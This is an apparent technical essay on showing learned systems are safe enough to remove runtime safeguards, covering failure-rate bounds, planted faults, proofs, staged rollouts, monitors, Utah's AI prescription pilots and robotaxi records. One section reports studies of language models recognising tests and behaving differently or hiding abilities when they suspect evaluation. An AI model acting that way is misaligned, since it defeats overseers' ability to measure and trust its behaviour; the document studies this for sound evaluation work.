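Suppose the limit on the failure rate is $L$, and let $D$ be the chance that a search finds at least one failure in a system that fails at that rate or more often. Such a system comes through the search clean with a probability of at most $1-D$. An empty search therefore rules out rates of $L$ and above with confidence $D$. For random testing with $n$ independent trials, the testers can calculate this chance as

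$$D = 1-(1-L)^n,$$

which is how 2,995 clean trials support a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. A directed search may have a much higher $D$ for the same number of runs, or its $D$ may be close to zero because its score leads it away from the failures. Unless the testers have some way to measure $D$, an empty search gives no upper bound at all, however much computing time went into it.

### Calibrating a search with planted faults

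One way to measure how well a search finds faults is to plant some and count how many it finds. For example, somebody outside the test team could train the policy to misbehave in 20 rare situations and keep the list secret. Suppose the search finds 18 of them and no other faults. If the 20 are a random sample of faults of this kind, the estimated chance of finding one is 90%, and with 95% confidence it is at least 72%.

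The detection rate affects how likely it is that a similar fault remains after a search finds nothing. If the testers thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of one real fault of the same kind as the planted ones, finding nothing would lower this to 9% at a detection rate of 90%, or to 22% at 72%. For a kind of fault that the search can't detect, the chance would stay at 50%. Faults that depend on a worn motor, for instance, will never appear in a simulator whose motors are always new, and planting faults in the policy won't reveal that the simulator leaves out wear.

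Twenty planted faults are also too few for strong claims. Even if the search found all of them, it would show with 95% confidence only that the search detects at least 86% of such faults. Raising that figure to 95% would require finding 59 out of 59. The planted faults must also cause failures at close to the maximum allowed rate, because a search that finds faults triggered once in 100 tasks may miss those triggered once in a million.

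Repeating the same search may not find more faults. If each search missed 10% of faults independently at random, two searches would together miss 1%. But if the score guiding the search doesn't indicate danger near the missed faults, a second search will probably miss them too. Trying a different score or another team's method would be a better use of the time.

Real failures from earlier versions of the system make a useful second set of test cases because nobody had to invent them. But they include only the failures that someone noticed, and the current policy may have learned to avoid those.

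### Why learned policies are hard to search

In ordinary software, testers can check which branches of the code their tests have run. A neural network performs much the same multiplications for every input, so a single test runs nearly all of its code but shows very little about how it behaves on other inputs. Testers can instead measure how well their tests cover the possible scenarios. Corso and colleagues describe several such measures, including the size of the largest region that contains no test.

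The number of tests needed for coverage grows quickly with the number of variables. Suppose six variables describe a scenario, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the policy fails only in a cube with sides of 0.01. A grid with ten values per variable takes a million tests, but its chance of hitting that cube is one in a million. Scoring how close each run came to failing helps only if the scores get worse as tests approach the cube. Learned systems can have isolated failure regions like this. In Angell and colleagues' tests, for example, rewording a question could make harmful answers far more common.

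Many systems also behave randomly, so a single safe run doesn't show that a scenario is safe. In *Beyond Component Testing*, a review of 262 papers, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) point out that an AI agent can take different paths from the same starting state. If a scenario leads to failure 10% of the time, testers need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid typically survived dozens of episodes from the starting poses that the predictor rated most dangerous.

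Simulator errors can hide real failures from a search or lead it to failures that are unlikely or impossible in the real system. Lee and colleagues gave the aircraft noiseless sensors, so no search in that simulator could find a failure caused by radar noise. They also left out the early traffic alerts that pilots receive, which made some sudden manoeuvres look more likely than they are. A search can return failures that depend on such flaws, because it looks for whatever makes the simulated system fail. Testers should therefore reproduce important failures in a more realistic simulator or on hardware before treating them as real, and should not assume that the simulator can show every failure of the real system.

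Retraining on the failures found makes the next search less informative. Suppose the team in the example retrains the policy until it handles the 18 situations the search detected. Repeating the search may now find nothing, although both undetected faults remain and the retraining may have added new ones. Uesato and colleagues saw something similar in one of their five humanoid agents, which handled every starting condition that had caused a failure in training but still fell from others. A team that repairs the failures it finds needs a new search method, with newly planted faults, to judge the repaired policy.

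### When a language model recognises the test

A test of a language model can fail to represent real use simply because it looks like a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers this a key problem for alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that the rate at which its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training.

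Many recent models can tell tests from real use. Li and colleagues gave 12 models records of conversations and agent tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored highest in its family.

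A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, or worse because it thinks its actions have no consequences. It may also hide an ability that the test is meant to measure. More trials of the same kind don't remove these biases, because they only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests it recognises.

Suppose a model completes 3,000 test tasks without a failure but suspects a test in 80% of them. If suspicion changes its behaviour, only the other 600 tasks show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The upper bound on its failure rate in that condition, at 95% confidence, is 3/600, or 0.5%, rather than the 0.1% calculated from all 3,000 tasks. If the model would suspect a test in 10% of real tasks, it could fail in up to about 0.45% of all real tasks, even if it never failed when suspicious. If it suspected a test as often in real use as in testing,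 the 0.1% bound would still hold. The bound for real use therefore depends on how much the rate of suspicion differs between testing and use, which the 80% figure alone doesn't show.

The figure also does not show how often suspicion changed the model's behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different forms of suspicion affect behaviour differently, so a single overall rate can mislead. Li and colleagues note that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the model may have noticed the test in some of the 600 tasks where it expressed no suspicion. They also cite experiments in which changing the internal activations linked to recognising tests altered safety-relevant behaviour, so recognition had a causal effect in at least those models.

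More realistic tests are the most direct remedy. AISI has built a tool that imitates the conditions of real use, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish the tool's output from real data. A team could check its own tests in the same way, by giving the model a mixture of test records and real ones. The team would have to repeat this check for each new model, since a new model may recognize a test that an earlier one did not. Removing the safeguard in the test should also not introduce any cue that would be absent in real use.

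### What a neural-network proof guarantees

Proof avoids the problem of missed cases because it covers every input in a stated range. Suppose a tiny network converts the distance to a wall, $x$ metres, into a speed of

$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1)$$

metres per second, and engineers want to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.5 for distances from 0 to 2 metres. A quick method bounds each term separately. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between −1 and 2. This is correct but too loose to prove the rule. The verifier can then split the range at 1 metre. Below 1 the second term is zero and $y = x$, while above it $y = x-(x-1) = 1$. The speed therefore never exceeds 1, which proves the rule without testing a single distance.

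Each unit of this kind can double the number of cases. A network with 300 of them has up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations, though a good verifier can rule out most of them without checking each one. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used their program Reluplex to prove properties of networks of this size that advise drones on avoiding collisions. In 2020, Corso and colleagues still considered networks with millions of parameters generally too large for such methods. By 2022, verification tools could handle an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but only for some questions about whether very small changes to a particular picture could alter its label.

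Proving that a policy stays safe over time is harder, because each action changes the next input. *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, describes a formal method for this called reachability analysis. It calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach and checks that the set contains no failure. Small errors in the calculation can accumulate until the set includes failures that could never happen. Published proofs of this kind have mostly covered systems with few state variables and networks far smaller than the image classifier.

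Language models are also hard to verify because, as Mirto and colleagues note, a proof needs an exact definition of failure, while goals such as "use tools safely" are partial and depend on context. A team might prove that an agent can never call a deletion command, but not that it will never give harmful advice.

### Barrier certificates and the model of the world

A barrier certificate avoids calculating every reachable state. It is a function $B$ that separates safe states from failures and meets three conditions:

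$$\begin{aligned} B(s) &\le 0 && \text{for every starting state,} \\ B(s) &> 0 && \text{for every failure state,} \\ B(s') &\le 0 && \text{whenever } B(s) \le 0 \text{ and } s' \text{ can follow } s. \end{aligned}$$

A barrier certificate uses a function $B$ to separate the states where the system starts from the states where it fails. No step can take the system across this boundary, so it never fails, however long it runs. In a learned barrier certificate, $B$ is a neural network, like the policy. A training program proposes a candidate, and a verifier looks for any state that breaks one of the certificate's conditions. If it finds one, that state goes into the training data for the next candidate. The guarantee comes from the verifier's final check, which must prove that no such state exists. If no candidate passes, the policy has not been shown to be safe or unsafe, because a safe policy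 can still be one for which the program fails to find a certificate.

The robot in the earlier wall example moves in time steps of a twentieth of a second. Let $d$ be the gap in metres, where a negative gap counts as a failure. Suppose a verifier proves that the policy never chooses a speed above the filter's limit of $2d$ metres per second. The gap after each step is then at least $0.9d$, so it can never become negative, and $B = -d$ is a barrier certificate. Within the model, removing the filter therefore adds no failures. Unlike the collision bound from filter distillation, this result needs no assumption about which states the policy visits.

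The proof holds only within the model. Suppose the model leaves out a slight slope in the floor that makes the robot drift towards the wall at 1 centimetre per second. If the policy always uses its full permitted speed, the gap after each step is $0.9d - 0.0005$. A robot that starts 1 metre away hits the wall after about two and a half seconds, even though the proof contains no errors.

Lee and colleagues point out that formal studies of complex systems often use simplified models or check only parts of the system. This limits how much a proof can help show that a system meets a very strict failure-rate target. If there is a 1% chance that the simplified model omits something that causes one failure in 1,000 tasks, that possible omission contributes 1 in 100,000 to the expected failure rate, even if the proof is perfect.

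Engineers can make the proof less fragile by including the drift. If the policy limits its speed towards the wall to twice the distance per second to a line 5 millimetres in front of the wall, and backs away by the same rule after crossing the line, then a drift of up to 1 centimetre per second can't bring the robot past the wall. Engineers can measure the drift at every time step, so evidence about it accumulates much faster than evidence about collisions. But showing that the drift exceeds 1 centimetre per second less than once in a million hours would again require counting rare events.

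## Removing the safeguard in stages

Simulator trials, searches and proofs all rely on a model of the world, and a team learns how good that model was only when the policy runs in real use without its safeguard. Removing the safeguard in stages limits the damage while the team finds out. The policy first runs where its mistakes do no harm, then where they do little harm, and the team gives it more freedom after each clean record.

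### Four stages and the exposure each allows

For example, an online shop might want an AI agent to decide 1,000 refund requests a day. A clerk currently approves every payment, and a failure is a refund that the shop doesn't owe. The figures in this example are invented.

| Stage | What the agent does | Exposure | Evidence gained | When to go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Proposes decisions while a clerk makes them | None | Wrong proposals on real requests | Restart the count after any retraining |
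| Low-harm action | Pays refunds up to $20 by itself | 10,000 refunds | How customers respond to its decisions | Failures exceed the limit, or a new kind appears |
| Review afterwards | Pays refunds up to $500, and a clerk checks each one within a day | 10,000 refunds | Failure rate on costly cases | As above, or reviewers fall behind |
| Sampled review | Pays refunds up to $500, and a clerk checks a random 5% | Open-ended | Slow changes in the failure rate | The sample raises an alarm, or the mix of requests changes |

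The exposure follows from the evidence of the stage before. If $u$ is the upper bound on the failure rate, $H$ the harm per failure and $B$ the loss that the shop will accept on average during the stage, the number of unprotected decisions should be at most

$$n = \frac{B}{uH}.$$

Suppose the agent makes no wrong proposals in 3,000 parallel decisions, which gives a bound of 0.1%. With a budget of $200, it can then pay 10,000 refunds of up to $20 each. That record wouldn't justify larger payments, because people who try to cheat the shop out of $500 may use different tricks. The agent should therefore keep proposing decisions on large refunds while clerks still make them. After 10,000 large-refund proposals with no errors, the bound is 0.03%, and a budget of $1,500 allows 10,000 payments of up to $500. At the original bound of 0.1%, the same budget would allow only 3,000.

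Customers may also learn that the shop now pays small claims without question, and the effect would first show up in the second stage. The shop could also have clerks keep reviewing a random half of the small refunds, to separate the effect of removing the clerks from that of, say, a seasonal rise in fraud.

Reviewing decisions afterward catches every failure that a clerk would notice, but too late to prevent it. With daily review, a new fault can affect 1,000 requests before anyone sees it, and with weekly review 7,000. Sampling adds to the delay. If reviewers check a share $s$ of decisions, an average of $1/s$ failures will have occurred by the time they find the first. At 5%, that is 20 failures, which would lose the shop in the example up to $10,000. The shop can choose $s$ based on how much money it can afford to lose.

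The team can return to an earlier stage only if the safeguard still exists. A shop that dismisses its clerks on entering the last stage can't go back, and clerks who haven't judged a refund for a year may have become worse at it. Part of the cost of a staged removal is therefore paying a few clerks to stay in practice. The team should also write down beforehand what will trigger a return to an earlier stage, because after a failure people are always tempted to find a reason not to count it.

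### Filters that step back when the policy is confident

A safety filter doesn't have to be fully on or fully off. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, vary its strictness from moment to moment. Their filter for a simulated racing car estimates the clearance $h$ that the car would keep if it began its best emergency manoeuvre now, and requires

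$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_t.$$

At each step, the filter lets the car use up at most a share $\gamma$ of its clearance. A second network estimates how familiar the current view is to the policy from its training, and the filter sets $\gamma$ between 0.08 for an unfamiliar view and 0.55 for a familiar one.

The researchers built the filter for normal grip and also tested it on a slippery track without giving it any information about the lower grip. The test tracks had sharper corners than the training tracks.

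| Filter | Crashes in 60 laps, normal grip | Crashes in 60 laps, low grip | Lap time, normal grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 60 | 23.6 s |
| Always strict | 0 | 0 | 31.4 s |
| Always permissive | 0 | 10 | 30.4 s |
| Adjusted by confidence | 0 | 0 | 30.2 s |

The adjusted filter was as fast as the permissive one and as safe as the strict one, though 60 laps without a crash only put an upper bound of about 5% per lap on the crash rate. The result was also partly luck, because the network can't observe grip. Its confidence fell at the sharp corners because their shape was new, and those happened to be the places where low grip mattered most. On a wet corner that was familiar from training, confidence would presumably stay high, and the filter would intervene less just when its model of the car was wrong. Borquez and Fisac call their results preliminary and make this link between low confidence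 and danger an explicit condition of the method.

When a filter is relaxed in stages, the final step of removing it can have a far larger effect than the earlier steps. With normal grip, switching from the strict filter to the permissive one added no crashes, but then removing the permissive filter added 45.

### Why repeated looks break an ordinary bound

A staged removal produces data every day, and the people in charge will check it every day. An ordinary 95% bound is valid for only one look, at a time fixed in advance. If a team stops and declares success as soon as the bound falls below its limit $L$, however many failures have occurred, it is in effect extending a zero-failure test repeatedly. One extension, as described earlier, raises the chance that a system failing exactly at the limit will pass from 5% to 7.6%, and five extensions raise it to about 13%. If the team keeps extending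 the test indefinitely, the chance approaches 100%, because random variation will eventually produce a good enough stretch.

To decide whether to restore the safeguard, a team might test each week's new data for a rise in failures. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the team has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. After a few of these, people tend to stop taking alarms seriously.

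### A test that allows any number of looks

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that stays valid no matter when data collection stops. It works like the winnings of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the claim that the failure rate is $L$ or higher. If that claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler can't expect to gain. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the claim is false.

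To set up the bets, choose a rate $q$ below $L$ that the policy might plausibly achieve. After each trial, multiply the winnings by

$$e = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1-q}{1-L} & \text{if the trial is clean} \\[2ex] \dfrac{q}{L} & \text{if it fails.} \end{cases}$$

If the failure rate is exactly $L$, the average factor is $L \cdot \frac{q}{L} + (1-L)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-L} = 1$. If the rate is higher, the average is below 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the winnings *ever* reach $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. For 95% confidence, the team can check the winnings after every trial and stop as soon as they reach 20.

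If the limit on the failure rate is 1 in 100 and the hoped-for rate is 1 in 500, each clean trial multiplies the winnings by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each failure divides them by 5.

| Trials so far | What happened | Winnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 1.0 |
| 100 | No failures | 2.2 |
| 200 | No failures | 5.0 |
| 201 | First failure | 1.0 |
| 401 | No further failures | 5.0 |
| 574 | No further failures | 20.1 |

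Without the failure, the test would have ended after 373 trials, compared with 299 for the fixed test. The 74 extra trials allow testing to continue after a failure, even if no extension was planned. The zero-failure test is also an e-process, with $q = 0$. Each clean trial multiplies the winnings by 1/0.99, so they reach 20 after 299 trials, but a single failure reduces them to zero permanently.

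The same bet in reverse gives a rule for restoring the safeguard. Suppose the failure limit is 1 in 1,000 and the team wants to detect a rise to 1 in 100. Each failure now multiplies the winnings by 10, and each clean trial reduces them by 0.9%. Two failures within the first 179 trials push the winnings above 20, which raises an alarm.

A long good record makes this alarm slower to respond. After 1,000 clean trials the winnings are down to about 0.0001, and it would take six failures in quick succession to bring them up to 20. The team can restart the bet at 1 every month, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. To keep the chance of a false alarm over a year below 5%, the team could allow a twelfth of that each month, which raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 240.

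### Watching a barrier certificate in use

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of bet to a proof of safety instead of a failure count. Each barrier certificate is a function $B$ for a system with random disturbances. $B$ must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, a system that starts at $B = 0.02$ has at most a 2% chance of ever becoming unsafe.

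The third condition may fail in use, because the training data missed something or the surroundings have changed. The monitor bets against it by multiplying its winnings at each step by

$$e = 1 + \lambda\,(B_{t+1} - B_t).$$

With $\lambda = 4$, a rise in $B$ from 0.10 to 0.15 multiplies the winnings by 1.2. The monitor sets $\lambda$ at each step from the recent changes in $B$, using a larger value when $B$ has been rising steadily and zero when it has been falling. It never sets $\lambda$ above $1/B$, which keeps the winnings from going negative.

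A simpler monitor would always bet $1/B$, so its winnings would equal the current value of $B$ divided by its starting value. It would raise an alarm when $B$ reached 20 times its starting value. That threshold is 0.4 if $B$ starts at 0.02, but 2 if it starts at 0.1, and by then the system may already be unsafe. In one simulated system with an invalid certificate, the simpler monitor exceeded the 5% alarm rate permitted for valid certificates from 24% of the starting states, while the adaptive monitor exceeded it from 79%.

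The researchers then tested the monitor on a robot arm controlled by a large pretrained policy. They introduced faults, such as rotating the arm's commands or pushing its hand with a constant force, and stopped the arm whenever the monitor raised an alarm. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace.

| Alarm setting | Unsafe runs out of 180 |
|---|---|
| No stop | 83 |
| Standard threshold, false alarms in at most 10% of runs | 40 |
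| Lower threshold early in the run, false alarms in at most 27% | 19 |

Faster detection required a weaker guarantee against false alarms, although no fault-free run raised an alarm. The method could not catch some of the remaining 19 because a strong force pushed the arm out within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated for an alarm. The guarantee also applies to each run separately, so a robot that does 1,000 runs a day under the standard threshold could have up to 100 false alarms a day on average.

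This monitor takes only 0.43 milliseconds per step, which matters because some detector has to keep running after the safeguard is removed, so that the team knows when to restore it. A warehouse that switches off its collision filter can still record how close its robots come to each other, and a company that stops blocking a chatbot's answers can still run the classifier on a sample of them. A detector that only records can't interfere with the policy, but it can't prevent a failure either. If it can stop the machine, as in the robot-arm test, the team has replaced one runtime safeguard with another.

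### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah is trying a staged removal in medicine. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported in October that the state had approved an AI from the company Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the stages:

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role | Minimum length |
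|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | No stated limit | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | Not stated |

To move up a stage, the AI needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

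The rule of three would put the error rate below about 3% after 100 patients without an error, and below about 0.6% after 500. ABC News gives no statistical reason for choosing those numbers. The agreement target also allows some disagreements, so an AI can pass the first stage with five in 100, which leaves an upper bound of about 10% on its disagreement rate. The bound is about 7% with 25 disagreements in 500.

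A disagreement may be harmless, so the rule about serious adverse events matters more. In the first stage, the number of these events is weak evidence about the AI, because two physicians have already stopped the prescriptions they thought dangerous. Only the second stage tests the AI alone, and 500 patients are too few to rule out a serious reaction rate of 1 in 200.

With two independent reviewers, Nolla can estimate how many bad prescriptions both miss. Suppose one physician objects to ten prescriptions, the other to eight, and six are the same. The second physician caught six of the first one's ten, a recall of 60%, so the second physician's eight suggest about 13 bad prescriptions in all. Together the two found 12, leaving about one that both missed. The true number would be higher if both physicians tend to overlook the same difficult cases.

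In the third stage, ten errors will have occurred on average by the time the sample includes one, unless a patient reports a side effect first. That seems acceptable for a mild cream, and Nolla's AI handles only topical treatments. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes the company's chief medical adviser as saying that the company had tested over 10,000 cases beforehand. If all of them had gone well, they would support a bound of 0.03% on the error rate, far lower than the first two stages can show. That bound would cover only errors that don't depend on live patients, who may take bad photographs or leave out part of their medical history.

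The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for twelve months and covers only the services in the company's proposal. It also forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs, which partly addresses the unfairness to anyone injured after a safeguard is removed.

Utah has asked for more evidence where a mistake could do more harm. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a pilot in which Legion's AI renews existing psychiatric prescriptions. Physicians review the first 250 requests before the pharmacy receives them and must agree with more than 98%. They review the next 1,000 after the pharmacy receives them and must agree with more than 99%. Monthly random samples follow. The pilot can pass these stages with at most four disagreements in 250 and nine in 1,000,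 which correspond to upper bounds on the disagreement rate of about 3.6% and 1.6%.

A third pilot shows that the requirements for advancing to the next stage can keep a system from moving ahead too early. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that it was still in its first stage after seven months. Physicians had agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended, which would fail Nolla's 95% target. But when the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of all cases at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. The second physician therefore sided with the AI in about two thirds of the disputed cases. If physicians disagree with each other this often, a target of 99% agreement partly measures how consistent the reviewers are with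 one another. The company's own physicians supplied these figures, and the state has begun an independent review.

About three months in, no one had reported a serious safety incident to the state, but a medical practitioner was still authorizing every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The page also reports that outside testers found potential vulnerabilities when they tried to trick the system. Patients' ordinary requests would probably never have exposed these vulnerabilities.

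### How far a robotaxi would have to drive

Robotaxi companies have removed a human safeguard on a much larger scale. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how many test miles could justify this. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, the car would have to drive

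$$\frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Showing that cars which really are 20% safer than human drivers are safer at all would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years. Less serious events are much easier to study. Human drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to match them.

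Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish safety before deployment. A company that removes its safety drivers must therefore rely on indirect evidence about deaths when it does so, and collect the direct evidence afterwards.

### What companies knew before removing the driver

Waymo published the most informative record in October 2020, the month it opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al.) covers 6.1 million miles, all but 65,000 of them with a safety driver. Whenever the driver had taken over, engineers used the replay method described earlier to simulate what the car would have done alone. The cars had 18 actual contacts with other vehicles, people or objects, and the simulations added 29.

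With safety drivers, the cars had one contact per 340,000 miles. Including the simulated contacts raises the rate to one per 130,000 miles, and by this count the safety drivers had a recall of about 62%. None of the 47 contacts was likely to cause severe injury. Even so, 6.1 million miles give an upper bound of one severe crash per 2 million miles, while human drivers have roughly one per 4.4 million, according to a comparison Waymo published later. The mileage alone couldn't show that the cars had as few severe crashes as human drivers, so the decision also depended on simulation, closed-course tests and engineering judgement.

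Nuro, which supplies the driving system for a service planned by Uber and the carmaker Lucid, reached the same step in November 2026. Kothari reports in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* that more than 100 cars had been testing on public roads, each with a human supervisor. Faisal (2026) adds in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* that Nuro used large-scale simulation and first ran driverless tests on a closed course in Las Vegas, with staged pedestrian encounters and right-of-way violations by other drivers.

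Nuro also limited its exposure, as a company should when removing a safeguard in stages. Electrek reports that California's permit covers two counties and speeds up to 45 miles per hour. The first driverless tests cover four cities. According to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026), employees will be the first to ride without a driver, and the companies expect to admit the public in early 2027.

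A supervised fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day for 300 days, would cover 3 million miles. If safety drivers prevented 62% of would-be crashes and the fleet had no crashes, the upper bound on the cars' own crash rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, a little higher than the 1.9 that Kalra and Paddock gave for human drivers. Simulating each takeover, as Waymo did, would provide far more evidence from the same miles. Three million miles would provide almost no evidence about the rate of deaths.

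Tesla's removal of its safety monitors was harder for outsiders to judge. Its service in Austin began in June 2025 with a monitor in the front passenger seat. By mid-January 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes there to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, over what outside estimates put at about 800,000 miles. Tesla had the crash descriptions withheld as confidential, so the public couldn't see how serious the crashes were or what the monitors had done.

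Later that month Tesla began sending out some cars with no monitor inside. Staff in other cars followed at least some of them, and remote staff supported the fleet. Whether this counts as removing the safeguard depends on what those staff can do. Someone in a trailing car who can stop the robotaxi is still a runtime safeguard, but with a longer reaction time and a worse view. Miles driven this way are good evidence of how the car performs alone only if the staff merely watch, or if Tesla counts each intervention as a possible failure.

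### What the driverless miles have shown since

Direct evidence now exists for Waymo. Waymo (2026) compared more than 220 million driverless miles, up to the end of March 2026, with human driving in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | Estimated crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 94% | 47 |
| Airbag deployment | 82% | 305 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 707 |

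The first row implies that human drivers would have had about 50 serious crashes, while Waymo's cars had about three. Three is a small number, but if the human figure is right, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is only 16% of the human rate. The comparison counts every crash regardless of who caused it, so nobody can explain away a failure by blaming another driver.

The data are much weaker for a single new city. Waymo had no serious crashes over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A car as dangerous as a human driver would have a 30% chance of having none, and the upper bound on Waymo's rate is 2.5 times the human rate. Waymo's case for Atlanta therefore depends on less serious crashes, where its reductions were statistically significant, and on its record elsewhere.

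Deaths remain the hardest case. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about 2.4 deaths over 220 million miles. Waymo's cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week, so they cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about 16 months but would need about 50 years to cover the 11 billion. The software keeps changing during that time, so the result is an average over many versions of the system.

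Comparisons with human drivers, including this one, leave out the option of keeping the safeguard. The same cars might have crashed even less with attentive safety drivers.

Crash statistics can also miss a failure that matters. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. By early December, the school district in Austin had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, some of them after a software update meant to fix the problem. No child had been hurt, so these cases did not appear in the injury figures. They were recorded by cameras on the buses, which did not belong to Waymo. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils were getting on and off. Waymo declined and recalled its software instead.

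Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had to go back a stage. In October 2023, one of its driverless cars in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the state believed the company had withheld footage of the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide. It returned to the road in 2024 with safety drivers, but General Motors ended the robotaxi service that December.
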